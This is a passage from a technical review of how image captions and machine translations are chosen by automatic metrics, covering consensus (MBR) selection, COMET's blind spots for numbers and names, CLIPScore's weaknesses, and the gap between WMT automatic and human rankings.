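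Human judgments in a separate study, *Language Models for Image Captioning* (Devlin, Cheng and colleagues, 2015), gave a different ranking. Judges compared a system's caption with a human one for each of 1,000 validation images and said which was better or whether they were equal. Five people judged each pair. The table combines the results from both papers. BLEU is lower on these images than on the test set because the images are different and have four human captions each.

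| System | BLEU-4 | Better than the human caption | At least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, using BLEU | 26.0 | 5.5% | 27.6% |
| Consensus, using CIDEr | 25.1 | 6.3% | 26.5% |
| Generating system | 25.7 | 7.8% | 34.0% |
| Generating system with added re-ranking | 27.3 | 5.7% | 34.2% |

The first three systems have nearly the same BLEU score, but judges clearly preferred the generating system. The study does not prove that consensus selection caused this preference. The copying system also drew its candidates from captions of other pictures, which will often get something wrong however the system selects them. The generating system also selected among candidates, writing up to 500 and ranking them partly by a learned measure of how well each matched the image.

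The last row tests selection more cleanly, though it doesn't test consensus. Devlin, Cheng and colleagues kept the generating system's 500 candidates and added a second captioning network's scores to the ranking, with weights set to maximise BLEU on validation images. BLEU rose by 1.6 points, but the share of captions at least as good as a human's rose by only 0.2 points, far less than the uncertainty in a sample of 1,000 images. The captions also became more repetitive, with the number of different captions falling from 47.0% to 28.5% of the 20,244 images.

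All the systems often repeated captions. Only 36.6% of the copying system's captions were distinct, compared with 99.4% of those written by people, but the share was even lower, at 33.1%, for a network that did not use consensus selection. Consensus selection is therefore not the only cause of generic captions.

### Why human captions can score lower than machine captions

The copying system scored more than six BLEU-4 points higher than people at describing COCO photographs, but human judges found its captions much worse. They judged a copied caption to be at least as good as one a person had written for the same picture in about 27% of cases. If they had compared two human captions of the same picture, each would have been at least as good as the other in at least half of cases.

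The discrepancy arises because similarity metrics give higher scores to typical captions, and any one person's caption is not very typical. Suppose captions are points in space, with people's captions scattered independently around a centre at an average squared distance of $\sigma^2$. The average squared distance from a human caption is then $\sigma^2$ for a caption at the centre but $2\sigma^2$ for another human caption, because both human captions vary. The central caption therefore scores better, even if every human caption is better written and more informative. BLEU doesn't measure distance in this way, but it also tends to favour typical captions, and consensus selection selects for them.

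A system that outscores people on a metric of this kind has therefore not shown that it describes pictures better than they do. METEOR, which penalises unusual wording less, put people ahead of every system in the comparison. With 40 human reference captions per image instead of five, the copying system's CIDEr lead over people shrank from 0.032 to 0.006, but its BLEU-4 lead remained large, at 54.2 to 47.1.

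### Consensus in a caption-ranking contest

Teams in the NICE image captioning contests optimised directly for these metrics. *NICE* (2023), the report on that year's contest, reports that CIDEr decided the ranking. The winner beat the runner-up by 325.7 to 324.9 on CIDEr, but the runner-up was ahead on all seven other measures.

One track of the 2024 contest dealt only with selection. The organisers supplied 20,000 images with about 60 machine-written captions each, and entrants had to choose the most accurate and thorough caption for every image. The organisers compared each choice with five undisclosed human captions of the same image. *Technical Report of NICE Challenge at CVPR 2024* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry called ECO that came third by CIDEr, second by SPICE and METEOR, and first by BLEU.

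ECO combines two scores. The first is the similarity between caption and image, summed over five image-text models. The second is a consensus score, which is CIDEr with other candidates in place of human captions. Before computing it, ECO removes captions with an unusual format, such as those of fewer than five words, and then keeps the half of the pool that an image-text model scores as most relevant.

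| Selection rule | CIDEr | SPICE | METEOR | BLEU (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text similarity | 176.83 | 30.06 | 34.84 | 57.88 |
| Consensus | 202.89 | 31.21 | 35.79 | 67.07 |
| Both, equal weights | 212.44 | 32.41 | 36.98 | 67.90 |
| Both, more weight on similarity | 218.47 | 33.46 | 37.98 | 67.58 |
| The same, preferring short captions | 220.53 | 33.01 | 37.68 | 69.20 |

(These CIDEr scores are on a scale 100 times larger than the COCO scores above.)

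The fourth rule multiplies the image-text score by 3.52. Jeong and colleagues added this factor because the highest consensus scores were about three times as large as the highest image-text scores, so consensus largely determined the choice when the two were weighted equally. With equal weights, adding image-text similarity to consensus changed only 5,396 of the 20,000 choices, while adding consensus to image-text similarity changed 18,217.

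The first two rows show that a caption's agreement with other candidates predicts its CIDEr score against human captions well. That is useful in a contest, but it is weak evidence that the captions are better, because the scorer and the main evaluator use the same formula. SPICE and METEOR, which ECO did not use for selection, rose slightly, but they are only a partial check because they use the same five human captions as CIDEr.

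Replacing image-text similarity with consensus raised CIDEr by 26.1 points and SPICE by 1.2. Moving from consensus to the weighted mix raised CIDEr by less (15.6 points) but SPICE by more (2.3). Since SPICE does not compare word sequences, it is plausible that consensus mostly improved the match in wording and that image-text similarity contributed more of the improvement in content.

The last step looks most like metric exploitation. When the two best captions had nearly equal scores, ECO returned the one with fewer words. CIDEr rose by 2.1 points and BLEU by 1.6, but SPICE and METEOR fell. METEOR gives more weight to covering the content of the human captions than to avoiding extra words, so it would fall if the shorter captions left out relevant details. Jeong and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a good caption contains only essential expressions, but the contest asked for thorough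 captions as well as accurate ones.

Human ratings could show whether the captions that scored 220.53 are better than those that scored 176.83, but the ECO report contains none. It also gives no score for captions chosen at random from the pool, so the table does not show how much any selection rule helped.

### Consensus among samples from one model

The same method works with candidates from a single captioning model. For 1,000 COCO images, Jinnai and colleagues sampled captions from BLIP-2, a vision-language model released in 2023. They measured the similarity between captions with BERTScore, which uses a language model to match words by meaning in context, and graded the selected captions with BLEU.

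They compared two ways of averaging. The ordinary rule counts every sample equally. The model-based rule counts each distinct caption once and weights it in proportion to the probability the model assigns it. Suppose three captions appear two, two and one times in a sample of five, and their probabilities are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The ordinary rule gives them weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, while the model-based rule gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

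| BLEU on COCO, by number of samples | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 27.12 | 28.46 | 30.42 | 31.51 | 33.24 |
| Model-based rule | 28.75 | 30.56 | 33.12 | 34.25 | 34.96 |

BLEU rose steadily with the size of the pool, even though the captions were selected by BERTScore. This is better evidence that the captions improved than a rise in BERTScore would be. But both metrics give higher scores to captions close to what people typically write, and the experiment had no human judges, so it doesn't show whether the selected captions were more accurate or just more typical.

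The model-based rule's advantage was less consistent. On nocaps, a dataset with many objects that COCO lacks, the model-based rule scored 27.27 with 64 samples, while the ordinary rule scored 31.42. A variant that corrects for the model's bias toward short captions reached 32.68.

Jinnai and Ariu's captioning experiment shows how a small change in the scorer can favour a particular metric. They also drew 64 captions per image from BLIP-2, but measured similarity between captions with CLIP's text vectors. One of the faster methods they tested first narrowed the pool by word overlap. It achieved a higher BLEU score than full consensus selection, even though it was meant only to save computation. They suggest that word overlap acted as a second scorer, one closer to BLEU than CLIP similarity is.

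Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, split the MBR score into four factors and varied the weight of each. One factor is a given comparison caption's share of all the similarity in the pool. Raising its weight gives typical captions more influence over the choice, so the rule favours consensus more strongly. In tests that included BLIP-2 captions for COCO and nocaps, this raised BERTScore. But BERTScore was also the similarity function, so the gain could come from closer agreement with the metric alone. The paper reports the results as relative changes and includes no human ratings of the captions. They also found that the effect of the weights depended more on the similarity function than on the task (captioning, summarisation or translation), so experiments on translation, where learned metrics often serve as the similarity function, are relevant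 to captioning too.

### Isolated and shared errors

The main argument for consensus selection is that it removes mistakes that only a few candidates make. Devlin, Cheng and colleagues chose it for their copying system partly because a caption that suits many similar pictures is less likely to mention something incorrect. The false caption in the four-caption example lost for this reason.

This also protects consensus selection from the rare captions that other scorers overrate, which make large pools risky for those scorers. A rare caption has little in common with the rest of the pool, so it seldom wins, however large the pool is.

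The BLIP-2 experiments are consistent with this. Jinnai and colleagues' main results use a sampling method that excludes improbable words, but they also tried unrestricted sampling, which produces odd captions more often. With four samples per image on COCO, captions selected from the unrestricted pool scored 4.4 BLEU points lower than those from the restricted pool. With 64 samples, they scored only 1.7 points lower. On nocaps the gap narrowed less, from 7.0 points to 5.8.

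Consensus does not protect against an error that most candidates share, and captions from one model often share errors because they come from the same training. Suppose that 40% of a model's captions call a donkey a horse, and that a system draws 64 captions independently and follows the majority. The majority will be wrong about 4% of the time. If 60% of the captions contain the error, the majority will be wrong about 93% of the time, so selection does worse than picking one caption at random. In that case, a larger pool makes the wrong choice even more likely.

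The quality of the chosen caption therefore depends heavily on which captions are in the pool. On the 20% of COCO validation images most similar to training photographs, the copying system scored 33.2 BLEU and the generating system scored 29.9. On the 20% least similar, the copying system scored 18.4 and the generating system scored 20.9. When few similar photographs exist, the copied captions can agree on things that the new picture does not show.

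One remedy is to check the candidates against the image before comparing them with one another. ECO uses two filters, one of which does this. Together they raised the CIDEr score of consensus selection from 192.98 to 202.89 and improved every other metric in the report. The check relies on an image-text model, which also misses some mismatches between caption and image.

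## What translation shows about selecting with a learned metric

Most of the captioning experiments above lack human ratings, so they don't show whether higher scores came from better captions. Machine translation offers more direct evidence. Translation systems often use MBR decoding to pick from a hundred or more candidates with metrics trained on human ratings, and professional translators regularly judge the results. The effects may differ in size for captions, since a source sentence constrains what a translation can say more than a picture constrains what a caption can say.

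COMET, BLEURT and COMETKiwi are learned metrics that predict a human rating of a translation's quality. COMET uses the source sentence, the translation and a human reference translation. BLEURT leaves out the source, while COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET, leaves out the reference and so is the counterpart of a reference-free caption metric.

### Gains on the selecting metric and on others

*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, September 2026) measured how selecting by one metric changes the scores on others. A small translation model produced 256 German candidates for each English sentence taken from the 2022 test set of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The study used each of five metrics in turn as the similarity function in MBR decoding. One of them, chrF, counts matching sequences of characters.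 The table gives the change in each score compared with the model's output without MBR selection.

| Selecting metric | BLEU | chrF | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| chrF | +0.1 | +2.0 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| BERTScore | 0.0 | +1.0 | +1.9 | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| BLEURT | −1.4 | −0.1 | +0.9 | +7.4 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
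| COMET | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +8.0 | +4.9 |

The columns use different scales, so a gain of 8.0 in COMET is not directly comparable with a gain of 0.9 in BLEU. But Soetedjo and colleagues also report the highest score that any choice from the pool could reach on each metric, so each gain can be expressed as a share of the possible gain. Selection by COMET achieved a smaller share on metrics less like COMET, falling from 75% on COMET itself to 56% on COMETKiwi and 24% on BLEURT, while the BLEU score fell.

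The rise in COMETKiwi may not be independent confirmation. COMETKiwi never compares a translation with other translations, but it shares much of COMET's design and also learned from human ratings, so the two metrics may overrate the same translations. Agreement among learned metrics can be misleading. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024), translations selected with the reference-free metric MetricX-QE scored higher than unselected ones on six other learned metrics, but human raters found the selected ones worse.

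The fall in BLEU is also hard to interpret. BLEU penalizes good translations that use different words from the reference, and chrF, which also compares surface text, rose by 0.5 under the same selection rule. In Kovacs and colleagues' data, BLEU's rank correlation with human ratings of individual translations was only 0.06 for English–German and 0.10 for Chinese–English, compared with 0.10 and 0.27 for the 2022 version of COMET. Surface metrics did better in an older comparison of whole systems. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared metrics from 2020 with detailed expert ratings and found that BLEU and similar metrics matched those ratings about as well as the average metric did. A loss of 0.5 BLEU could therefore reflect a harmless change of wording or a small loss of accuracy, and only human ratings could show which.

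### More comparison texts are not more candidates

MBR decoding compares each candidate translation with a set of texts called pseudo-references. Soetedjo and colleagues increased the number of pseudo-references from 4 to 256 while keeping the number of candidates at 256. Scores on all six metrics rose under all five selection rules. When they selected with COMET, for example, the COMET score rose from 82.3 to 83.1 and the BLEU score from 21.9 to 22.7.

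This result does not test the paper's statement that expanding the search makes overfitting worse, though the two seem to conflict. The experiment added pseudo-references, which make each candidate's average score less noisy, but kept the number of candidates fixed. As described earlier, the danger of a larger candidate pool is that it is more likely to contain a translation the metric overrates.

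### Wrong numbers and names

Consensus selection is supposed to remove mistakes that only a few candidates make, which works only if the similarity function penalises them. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that COMET barely penalised wrong numbers and names. They tested translation between German and English in both directions, drawing 100 translations of each sentence to use as both candidates and pseudo-references. For a German sentence about a musician who left a band in 1970, COMET selected a translation with the year 1980, and for another sentence it selected one that misspelled the Algerian president's name, "Tebboune", as "Tebboene". COMET selected such errors even though most candidates had the right number or name.

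Amrhein and Sennrich then checked all the numbers in the selected translations. About 4.4% were wrong when the translations were selected with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++ (a variant of chrF), 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% with the 2021 version. For translation into German, selecting with either version of COMET also led to more translations with wrong names than selecting with the surface metrics.

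A second test measured the blind spot directly. Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to correct translations, such as replacing a digit in a number or a letter in a word, and recorded how far the 2020 COMET score fell. The average drop was 0.037 for a change to a number, 0.068 for a name and 0.232 for an ordinary noun. Replacing a single digit lowered the score least, although it can move a date by decades. The score still fell by only 0.068 for numbers and 0.123 for names, against 0.360 for nouns, when human translations replaced the sampled pseudo-references, which were often poor and might have hidden the errors.

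Amrhein and Sennrich also tried to repair COMET by retraining it with about 61,000 extra translations that contained deliberate mistakes and had lower ratings. The retrained COMET selected fewer wrong numbers and names than the original, but for both kinds of error, and in both directions of translation, it still did worse than the better of the two surface metrics. They suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers, and different rare words, too similarly for retraining to separate them easily.

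Retraining changed COMET's correlation with human rankings of translation systems by at most 0.006 on average. That correlation is the usual test of a metric, so the usual test would not have revealed the blind spot or shown that retraining had partly fixed it.

The 2021 version was worse than its predecessor, so a newer metric is not necessarily safer. Amrhein and Sennrich tested no later versions, so their results don't show how current ones treat numbers and names. Later metrics in the COMET family still reward some serious mistranslations. In one of Kovacs and colleagues' examples, a Chinese seller says that an item has not shipped yet but can go out in the afternoon. Selecting with XCOMET-XXL, a 2023 relative of COMET, produced a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. In this case, the 2022 version of COMET scored the mistranslation below the model's ordinary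 output.

### Human ratings and ensembles of metrics

Kovacs and colleagues drew 128 translations of each passage from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a large language model. They compared the translation each metric selected with the model's greedy output, which is produced by taking the most probable word at every step. Raters marked errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs, and serious errors counted for more.

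Selecting translations with a single learned metric generally did not improve on greedy output, and in four combinations of metric and language pair, the selected translations were significantly worse. The ratings suggest that this was because selection tended to make translations less accurate, though it often made them more fluent, especially in widely spoken languages.

Selecting with an ensemble of metrics did better. Each metric ranked the 128 candidates, and the system returned the candidate with the best average rank. The most successful ensemble combined learned metrics with surface metrics such as BLEU and chrF. It clearly beat greedy output overall and had the best human ratings in five of the six language pairs. It scored worse on MetricX, one of its own metrics, than selection by MetricX alone did, so anyone who relied on MetricX would have chosen the wrong system.

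The table gives the average error points for user reviews translated from Chinese into English, where the gain in fluency and the loss of accuracy are especially clear. Lower is better.

| Type of error | Greedy output | Selection by MetricX | Selection by the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.23 | 2.36 | 1.35 |
| Fluency | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Other | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Total | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.06 |

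The ensemble kept much of the gain in fluency and avoided most of the loss in accuracy. But it didn't help on Chinese news, where the ensemble and MetricX both scored 3.90 and greedy output scored 3.56.

An ensemble can help because the errors of its metrics partly cancel. If four metrics have independent errors of equal size, averaging them halves the standard deviation of the error. The benefit is smaller if the metrics share errors. The mistranslation about stock shows how varied metrics can help. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both rated it above the greedy output, but COMET and a version of COMETKiwi rated it below, and all the ensembles that raters judged chose a different translation.

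Earlier studies cited by Kovacs and colleagues found that people did prefer translations selected by a single learned metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection mainly improved the fluency and style of older models' translations, and that newer models are already so fluent that the remaining gain is smaller than the loss of accuracy. Their ratings cover only one translation model, with one rater per translation, so the finding needs repeating with other models.

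### A repair that smooths the similarity scores

Soetedjo and colleagues propose a repair that needs only one metric. Let $m_{ij}$ be the similarity of candidate $i$ to pseudo-reference $j$, and let $M$ be the table of all these scores. Ordinary MBR decoding averages each row of $M$ and picks the candidate with the highest average. The repair first rewrites the table by singular value decomposition (SVD), as a sum of simple patterns:

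$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \cdots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots$$

In each pattern, an entry is the product of one number for the candidate, one for the pseudo-reference and the overall strength $\sigma$. The method, called SVD-MBR, keeps the one, two or three strongest patterns, discards the rest as noise and then averages the rows as usual. (It first puts all the scores on a standard scale, which doesn't affect the ordinary ranking.)

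If the method keeps only the first pattern, the new score of candidate $i$ is, up to a factor common to all candidates,

$$\sum_j v_{1j}\, m_{ij}.$$

This is a weighted sum of the original similarities, where $v_{1j}$ is the weight of pseudo-reference $j$. Pseudo-references that best reflect the main pattern of scores get more weight, which can reduce the influence of a few odd comparisons. But if the metric overrates a candidate against nearly every pseudo-reference, as COMET can when a candidate gets a number wrong, the overrating is part of the main pattern and the method is likely to keep it.

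The measured effects were small. When selecting with BLEURT and keeping one pattern, the method lowered BLEURT by 1.0 and raised BLEU by 0.6, recovering about two fifths of the BLEU loss. When selecting with COMET, it changed no metric by as much as 0.2, however many patterns it kept, and the BLEU loss remained. When selecting with BLEU, it worsened the average of the other metrics. The paper concludes that SVD-MBR prevents metric overfitting, but these results support only a modest reduction in overfitting for some metrics. The study includes no human ratings, so the higher scores may not reflect better translations.

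### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

WMT runs a yearly contest in which translation systems from research groups and companies translate the same texts. Its organisers publish a preliminary ranking based on automatic metrics, called AutoRank, and later an official one based on human judgments. According to *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024), that year's AutoRank averaged two metrics, MetricX and COMETKiwi. The organisers chose metrics with different designs to limit bias.

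The 2025 version added XCOMET and two language models as judges. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, 2025) still warned that the ranking might favour systems that use MBR decoding or a reference-free metric to choose among candidates. The language-model judges were meant to reduce this bias, but some entrants had already trained their systems to score well with the same judging method.

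*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) gives the official results. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first by AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs with human evaluation, but human judges gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a higher average score than Shy-hunyuan-MT in 14 of the 16. The table shows five pairs. The best system has an AutoRank of 1, and higher values are worse. Human scores run from 0 to 100.

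| Translation from English into | AutoRank, Shy-hunyuan-MT | AutoRank, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human score, Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human score, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Czech | 1.0 | 3.4 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a strong system, and the best of the smaller, open models in ten language pairs. Its very low score in Egyptian Arabic is unlikely to reflect careless judging, because the three annotators agreed closely. Several other systems that AutoRank placed near the top also scored below 4 there, which suggests that they shared a basic fault, perhaps using standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect.

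Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arose because the developers trained Shy-hunyuan-MT to score well on XCOMET and with a language-model judge. Training on a metric differs from using it to choose among finished candidates, although both can exploit the same errors in the metric. Other systems also fell in the human ranking, and at least some of them had used metrics in training or to re-rank candidates. The contest therefore shows that AutoRank can overrate systems tuned to metrics, but not how much of the effect comes from re-ranking and how much from training.

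The bias also affects which systems humans judge. In 2025 the organisers could get human evaluation for only about 18 systems per language pair, and they used AutoRank to choose them. AutoRank was the official result for the rest. A system tuned to the metrics could therefore take a better system's place in the human evaluation. WMT (2026) again relied on human evaluation for the main translation contest.

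## Choosing the caption that an image-text model rates closest to the image

Image-text scorers compare each candidate caption with the image, which consensus selection does not do. The best-known scorers use CLIP. They detect captions of the wrong scene very well but often miss a wrong detail in a caption of the right scene. This is a serious weakness for selection because candidates from a single model often differ only in their details.

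### What CLIP learns

CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both networks until the vectors for an image and its caption point in similar directions.

Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues (2024), in *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training*, set out the training objective. The networks receive a batch of $N$ images with their captions. For image $i$, the loss is

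$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(c_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(c_j, v_i)/\tau)},$$

where $v_i$ is the image's vector, $c_j$ is the vector of caption $j$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest competitors count. A matching term compares each caption with all $N$ images. The loss is low when an image is much closer to its own caption than to the other $N-1$.

Those other captions usually describe unrelated pictures. If the correct caption is "Two dogs chase a cat" and the others describe a bowl of soup and a harbour at sunset, the words "dogs" and "cat" are enough to identify it. Word order would help only if the batch also contained a caption such as "A cat chases two dogs", counting only if it contained one such as "Three dogs chase a cat", and negation only if it contained one such as "A cat with no dogs around". Random batches of web captions seldom contain captions this similar,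 so the objective does little to make the networks encode these distinctions.

### CLIPScore, PAC-S and UMIC

For a caption with vector $c$ and an image with vector $v$, Hessel and colleagues define

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5\,\max(\cos(c, v),\, 0).$$

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine between the image and caption vectors by 2.5 to stretch the observed range, about 0 to 0.4, to roughly 0 to 1. None of the observed cosines was negative, so in practice the caption with the highest CLIPScore is the one whose vector makes the smallest angle with the image's.

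PAC-S uses the same calculation with a factor of 2 and a fine-tuned version of CLIP. For each picture and caption in a cleaner dataset, a captioning model writes a second caption and an image generator makes a second picture. Training treats these as additional correct matches. This improves the examples of good captions but adds no wrong captions that differ from the right one in a single detail.

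UMIC is a version of UNITER, another model pretrained to match images and texts, that was fine-tuned to tell human captions from wrong captions easily mistaken for them.

### Captions that differ only in the answer

Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, tested all three metrics on captions made from VQA questions. They collected wrong answers from ALBEF, a VQA model, and had a language model turn each question and answer into a sentence such as "The color of the grass is brown". They did the same with the correct answer, so the captions in each pair differed only in the answer.

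CLIPScore failed to rank the right caption first in 46.3% of 38,383 pairs, UMIC in 46.0% and PAC-S in 46.8%. Random choice would fail in 50%. In a sample of 2,000 pairs, the majority of five people chose the wrong caption in 15.4%.

Errors in the data explain a little of this. An expert who checked 100 of ALBEF's supposedly wrong answers found that 10 were right. If both captions are right in a tenth of all pairs, even a perfect scorer would be marked wrong in about 5% of cases.

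A second experiment compared four answers to each of 23,841 questions about numbers, times, colours and brands. Ahmadi and Agrawal rescaled the average scores in the table separately for each metric, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Answer in the caption | CLIPScore | UMIC | PAC-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.501 | 0.487 | 0.576 |
| Plausible wrong answer | 0.474 | 0.242 | 0.527 |
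| Name of an object in the picture | 0.526 | 0.354 | 0.601 |
| Random answer | 0.458 | 0.275 | 0.522 |

CLIPScore and PAC-S gave their highest average scores to nonsensical captions that named something in the picture. For one photograph, CLIPScore gave "The color of the grass is giraffe" 0.736 and the correct caption, "The color of the grass is brown", 0.405.

UMIC separated right answers from plausible wrong ones fairly well here, but it was close to chance on ALBEF's mistakes. A likely reason is that a VQA model's mistakes tend to fit the picture. For example, a model asked the colour of someone's yellow trousers may answer "red" because there is a red car nearby. A system that selects among a model's own answers has to reject this kind of mistake.

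### Number of objects, size, negation and word order

Ahmadi and Agrawal then varied one property at a time. They wrote captions that correctly named one, two or three objects in each of 19,412 images. CLIPScore rose from 0.449 for one object to 0.512 for two and 0.561 for three. PAC-S also rose, while UMIC barely changed. It is reasonable for a more complete caption to score higher, but on CLIPScore the effect of naming more objects outweighed grammar. Captions that named three objects with their words in random order averaged 0.540, more than well-formed captions that named two.

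Object size also affected the scores. Across 24,610 images, CLIPScore and PAC-S gave higher average scores to true captions that named a large object than to true captions that named a small object in the same image, while UMIC did the reverse.

In a test of negation, 80,530 captions made from yes-or-no questions were each paired with a caption stating the opposite. CLIPScore scored the false caption higher in 41.4% of cases, UMIC in 44.2% and PAC-S in 41.8%.

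In a test of sensitivity to word order, the words of 214,354 captions were shuffled. CLIPScore did not score the original caption higher than the shuffled one in 34.3% of cases, compared with 9.2% for UMIC. PAC-S performed close to chance. UMIC may have done better because it was trained against difficult wrong captions, but that training did not help it with negation.

### Selecting a VQA answer by CLIPScore

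Suppose a VQA model proposes two answers to each question, one of which is right, and its own first choice is right 70% of the time. If the wrong answers resemble those in the 38,383 pairs, CLIPScore will pick the right one about 54% of the time. Replacing the model's first choice with CLIPScore's would lower accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

CLIPScore's small advantage over chance shrinks when the pool contains more wrong answers. If scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong answers, a 54% success rate on pairs means that right answers score only about 0.13 standard deviations higher on average. In a pool of one right and four wrong answers, CLIPScore would then choose the right one about 23% of the time, compared with 20% for a random draw.

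The result of choosing captions this way would vary with the type of question. Captions with right answers to "what animal" questions averaged 0.544 on CLIPScore, and those with wrong answers averaged 0.436. For "how many" questions, the wrong answers scored slightly higher (0.475 against 0.468), and for "what time" questions they scored much higher (0.469 against 0.405). The averages for right and wrong answers come from different questions, not matched pairs, but they fit what one would expect from CLIP's training, because an animal's name identifies a picture and a number or a time seldom does.

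The calculation's one weakness is that all the pairs come from questions ALBEF got wrong, and those questions may be harder than average for CLIPScore too.

### How the result depends on the pool

The 46% failure rate applies to pairs of captions with very similar wording. Ahmadi and Agrawal measured the word overlap between the right and wrong captions in each pair with an F1 score, which is 1 for identical wording and 0 for no shared words. The score averaged 0.725, compared with 0.224 between human captions and incorrect machine captions in Composite, a standard dataset for testing caption metrics.

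CLIPScore does far better when the wrong caption describes a different scene, as these results for CLIPScore show.

| Wrong caption in the pair | Right caption ranked first |
|---|---|
| A human caption of another picture | 99.3% |
| The right caption with one noun phrase replaced | 87.2% |
| The right caption with a VQA model's wrong answer | 53.7% |

The first two rows come from Hessel and colleagues. They also tested pairs of machine-generated captions of the same picture, and CLIPScore agreed with the majority of human raters in 70.4% of cases. A pool of captions from several systems, or copied from other photographs, probably contains many mismatches that CLIPScore can detect, which helps explain why image-text similarity improved the ECO contest entry. A pool of short answers to one question is close to the worst case for CLIPScore.

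### Searching for a caption sentence by sentence

A system that writes long captions can draft several versions of each sentence and keep the one that an image-text scorer rates highest before drafting the next. Most studies of this method measure hallucination, the mention of objects that are not in the image. The CHAIR metric measures the share of mentioned objects that are absent and the share of captions that mention at least one absent object.

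Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, ran an existing CLIP-guided method on LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model from 2023. The share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image, as measured by CHAIR, fell from 15.1% with greedy decoding to 9.5%. The captions became only slightly shorter and still mentioned 80.1% of the objects in the image, down from 81.3%. CHAIR relies on COCO's annotations, not on CLIP, so this is good evidence that the captions named objects more accurately.

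One scorer in the same study ran an object detector on the image and measured how many of the detected objects the caption mentioned, without penalising mentions of absent objects. Selecting captions with this scorer alone raised the share of the image's objects that were mentioned to 85.2%, but it also raised the share of mentioned objects that were absent to 24.2%. Mañas and colleagues combined it with a second scorer trained to detect hallucination. When the first scorer had three quarters of the weight, captions mentioned 81.6% of the image's objects, and only 7.7% of the objects they mentioned were absent. Both figures were better than those for greedy captions.

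Choosing each sentence by its own score can be shortsighted, because an accurate sentence may lead the model into describing something that isn't there. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension*, therefore trained a value model, VisVM, to predict the scores of later sentences as well. If $r_i$ is the CLIP similarity between sentence $y_i$ and the image, training makes the value $V$ satisfy, as nearly as possible,

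$$V(y_i) = r_i + \gamma V(y_{i+1}),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later sentences count. Ten people compared captions of 200 images without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred VisVM's caption to one from search with CLIP alone in 62.4% of comparisons.

*Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment* (Deria, Dukre and colleagues, 2025) describes ViMaR, a method that reduces the computation this search requires. ViMaR first generates 30 complete captions and keeps the one with the highest value. It then generates new sentences only where that caption matches the image poorly or omits an object.

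ViMaR also changes the reward in training. If a sentence's CLIP similarity $\delta$ is at least a threshold $\tau$, the reward is $\delta$. Below the threshold, the paper describes a negative penalty that grows with the gap, but its formula is $\tau - \delta$, which is positive. With a threshold of 0.25, a sentence with similarity 0.05 would get a reward of 0.20, while a better one with similarity 0.20 would get only 0.05. The intended formula is presumably $\delta - \tau$.

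Deria and colleagues compared the methods on 500 COCO images, using the VLM LLaVA-Next. In the best-of-30 row, GPT-4o chose among complete captions.

| Method | Captions with an absent object | Mentioned objects that are absent | Seconds per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 32.4% | 5.9% | 62 |
| Best of 30, chosen by GPT-4o | 27.1% | 5.2% | 668 |
| Search with CLIP | 28.4% | 5.5% | 286 |
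| Search with VisVM | 26.2% | 4.6% | 462 |
| ViMaR | 23.1% | 4.1% | 108 |

Each figure in the first column has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the order of methods with similar results may be wrong. The comparison also omits how many objects each method's captions mentioned, which matters because a caption can avoid hallucination by mentioning fewer objects.

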